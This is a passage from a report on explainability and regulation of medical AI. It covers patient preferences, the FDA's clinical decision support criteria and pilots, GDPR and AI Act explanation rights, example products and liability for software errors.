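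Many patients also want a doctor involved, even if the AI can explain its results. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* and found that the patients preferred explainable AI and decisions led by doctors. The patients were not a random sample, but *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025) found across nine studies a similar preference for doctors who use AI. Some of the cancer patients would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

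An explanation can't fully satisfy this wish for a doctor. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) describes an experiment in which 40% of people signed up for a free stress diagnosis from a human clinician, but only 26% did when a computer would make it, even though both groups saw the same accuracy figures. Woodruff's participants also valued negotiability, meaning the ability to ask for an exception. One German participant said that a decision about a hip replacement should depend on how much the patient is suffering. If software refuses the operation because a man's X-ray falls just short of the threshold, even a perfect explanation leaves him in pain and in need of someone with the authority to make an exception.

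## What does the law require to be explained?

If software alone refused a man in the European Union a hip replacement, he could usually ask for a person to reconsider and for an explanation of how the software reached its result. American device law gives patients no such rights, and explanation matters under it mainly because it helps decide which software the FDA regulates.

### Explaining instead of testing in the United States

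Software that diagnoses or treats disease normally counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing or the stream of readings from a glucose monitor.
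2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, but that doesn't make it illegal. Depending on the risk, the developer may have to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. For some low-risk software, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements. A developer whose software meets all four criteria, which include explaining its recommendations, can sell it without showing the FDA any test results.

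A fully automated system can't use this exemption. It fails the fourth criterion because no professional reviews its result before it takes effect, and it doesn't make recommendations to a professional. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, as is any software that reads an X-ray or a photograph of a mole, however well it explains its results. American law therefore requires testing for the systems with the least human review, much as London and Shah would.

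### What a doctor has to be able to review

The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version that the FDA had issued on 6 January. It isn't binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that they tell the doctor:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- what information it needs, how to obtain it and why it is relevant;
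- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, including the general method, the data and the results of any clinical studies;
- which facts about this patient matter, and what is missing or unexpected in her data.

Only the last item differs from patient to patient. The developer can write the rest once, like the leaflet that comes with a drug. The FDA adds that it helps if the doctor can see how the software's logic applied to her patient, such as which guideline criteria the patient met.

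A doctor can review the basis of a recommendation without having a causal explanation of the model's output. Suppose software recommends a treatment for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to a guideline. The doctor can read the guideline and check the patient's blood results, even if she could never follow the neural network that did the matching. Her reason to think the treatment will work comes from the studies behind the guideline.

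The FDA sometimes wants a modest explanation of the model. One of its examples is software that suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell exactly what information it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A list of those variables would resolve the last problem, and it wouldn't have to show what would happen to the patient if one of them changed.

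Software used for urgent decisions can fail to qualify for the exemption, no matter what it discloses. The FDA thinks a doctor facing a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may therefore be exempt, but the same software is a device if it predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, because of automation bias, which it expects to be worse when doctors are in a hurry.

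*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, criticises this reasoning. It points out that doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and that the only evidence the FDA cites for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. There is better evidence now, but some of it also casts doubt on the fourth criterion. In the CORA study, doctors often accepted wrong advice even when they could see its sources. The criterion requires software to make review possible. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it doesn't generally ask them to show that doctors who review the basis for the advice catch its mistakes.

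### What changed from 2022

The FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA has kept its reading of the statute but promised not to enforce it in these cases. The FDA hasn't said how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate.

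In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came as a list, even though a list might seem safer because the doctor has to choose from it.

The other changes are smaller. Some risk scores can now go unregulated. The FDA now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion instead of the third, with little practical effect. It also emphasizes avoiding information overload more than before, which makes sense because the extra numbers distracted people in the apartment experiments.

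The guidance mentions machine learning only as one of several methods a developer might have to describe, though Covington calls it silent on AI. It leaves open whether a language model's written reasons count as disclosing the basis for its advice. Since such reasons often leave out what determined the answer, a careful developer would give the doctor the guideline or study itself.

### Allowing devices first and evaluating them later

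The FDA also started a pilot in 2026 that some generative AI products can join, though it isn't specifically for them. The *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* covers devices for common chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. American manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before sale, while they supply a device through a new Medicare payment programme. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

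In return, the manufacturers collect data on how the devices perform and are expected to apply for authorisation later. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) acknowledges that the agency hasn't yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists four participants by 21 August. They include Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, and Cadence, whose tool helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs.

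The FDA suggests that applicants send safety data, performance goals and a plan for monitoring patients. Its list doesn't include explanations of individual results. But performance data can mislead, because people often start treatment when their blood pressure or depression is at its worst, and many would improve without it. Applicants will therefore need a comparison group to show that their devices helped.

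The FDA's work on generative AI is at an earlier stage. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks for comments and doesn't propose any rules. According to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual kind of testing.

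One idea in the paper is to assess the software somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The first would test clinical knowledge, safety and communication without involving patients. The second would check whether the device works in realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside doctors without letting it affect care. The FDA would treat a device as riskier the more independently it acts and the more harm a wrong output could do.

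The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). Clinicians might review a sample of the device's outputs. Reviewers can take a long time to find a rare error, so whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does.

### A patient's right to an explanation in Europe

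Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

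The exceptions are narrower for health data. A hospital generally needs the patient's explicit consent, or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The usual legal ground for using health data is that the hospital needs them to provide care, but that isn't enough for a fully automated decision. Consent must be freely given, so a hospital that relies on it should offer patients another way to get a diagnosis.

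Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Lawyers argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it is.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her little except that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that she had not received enough information, and another court then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

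The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The agency can't use the complexity of its calculations as a reason to refuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her data would have changed the result.

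In this report's terms, the court requires both fidelity and an explanation the person can understand. A plausible story that a language model made up afterwards would not meet this requirement, because it wouldn't describe what the software did. The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand why it went against them. Buijsman makes the same argument. For example, the hospital could tell the man who wanted a hip replacement how far his X-ray fell short of the threshold and whether his pain counted.

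But the right is to an explanation of the decision, and a medical decision can be easy to explain even when it rests on a mistake about causes. The pneumonia software's message about asthma might well satisfy the court, even though it could mislead the patient about her risk.

Companies can't avoid explaining a decision just by claiming a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

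### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include most diagnostic software, because it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must include information on its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its results and stop it.

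Neither article requires a causal explanation of each result, and Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each one. When certain systems identify someone from their face or other biometric data, the Act requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for diagnoses. A fully automated system could therefore comply if trained staff monitored it and could intervene, though regulators haven't yet shown how much monitoring they will expect.

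Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions based on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but few medical uses are on that list. These are mainly emergency triage, public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. Ordinary diagnostic software is high-risk under a different list, Annex I, so the woman whose melanoma the software missed would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, though she might have one under the GDPR.

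Where Article 86 applies, it covers both automated decisions and decisions a person made with the system's help. The person affected can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. A hospital could answer both questions without explaining how the model works internally.

None of these duties has much practical force yet for medical software. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July, postponed the main rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

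| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses in Annex III such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for medical devices under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, but they did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right it grants before December 2027.

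Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company selling to private clinics therefore has a reason to launch before the rules apply and then change its system as little as possible, which could discourage it from fixing faults. The European Commission may also limit duties under the AI Act where medical device law already gives equivalent protection.

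### Two products under these rules

Suppose one clinic uses software like IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina without a doctor. Another uses a program that suggests an antibiotic, and the doctor decides whether to prescribe it.

| | Retinal screening | Antibiotic suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| US device requirements | Apply, because it analyses images | May not apply, if the doctor can review the basis |
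| GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision | Probably | Probably not, if the doctor really decides |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From August 2028 | From August 2028, if it counts as a high-risk device |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No |

In the United States, the retinal system had to perform well in a trial, and the fourth criterion never became relevant. In Europe, a patient would probably be entitled to ask why the system cleared her. This is uncertain because the Court of Justice's case concerned credit, and a court would have to decide whether an all-clear affects a patient significantly enough. It should decide that it does if the all-clear means that she goes blind without treatment.

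IDx-DR's separate detectors for bleeding and other signs of disease would make her request easier to answer, because the clinic could tell her that the software found too few of these signs to refer her. The developers of a single network trained only to output "refer" or "don't refer" would struggle to describe the principles it applied. The GDPR therefore gives them a reason to build in some interpretability even if no clinician will use it.

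The antibiotic program is close to one of the FDA's examples, a program that recommends a particular drug based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If only one drug is appropriate, the FDA won't enforce device requirements, provided the program meets the other criteria. The doctor should be able to see the guideline the program followed and a warning if, for example, allergy information is missing from the record. She doesn't need a causal explanation of how the program chose the drug, because she can check the choice against the guideline.

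Small changes would make the program a device, such as having it identify the bacteria from spectroscopy data, which measure how a sample absorbs or gives off light. It would also become one if it warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the doctor would have to act at once. In Europe, software that guides treatment usually counts as a medical device even when the doctor can check its reasons, so the same program could need outside assessment there but not in the United States.

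The doctor's role also matters under the GDPR. The decision isn't solely automated if she considers the program's suggestion and makes up her own mind, but if she approves whatever appears on the screen, a patient could argue that the program made the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. Whether courts would apply this to a prescription is an open question.

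### Who is liable when the software is wrong?

No general rule in American law settles who is liable for an error by autonomous medical software. The November issue of Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that interested groups are still debating how liability for clinical AI should work. For now, courts have to apply older rules on negligence and defective products, and they don't always agree that software is a product.

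A doctor who uses the antibiotic program remains responsible for what she prescribes. If she accepts its suggestion of penicillin for a patient whose record shows a penicillin allergy, blaming the software doesn't excuse her. The company might share the liability if the program should have accounted for the allergy and didn't.

With the retinal system, no doctor makes the decision, so a patient would have more reason to sue the company. Digital Diagnostics has said that it accepts liability for its system's errors when clinics use it as instructed, and that it carries malpractice insurance. The clinic could still be liable for its own mistakes, such as photographing the wrong patient or failing to pass on a referral. The company and the clinic can agree by contract which of them pays, but the patient hasn't signed that contract and can normally still sue either one.

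A new European Product Liability Directive will make clear that software counts as a product. It is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient shows is likely. The company then has to disprove it, which will be harder if it can't explain what its software did.
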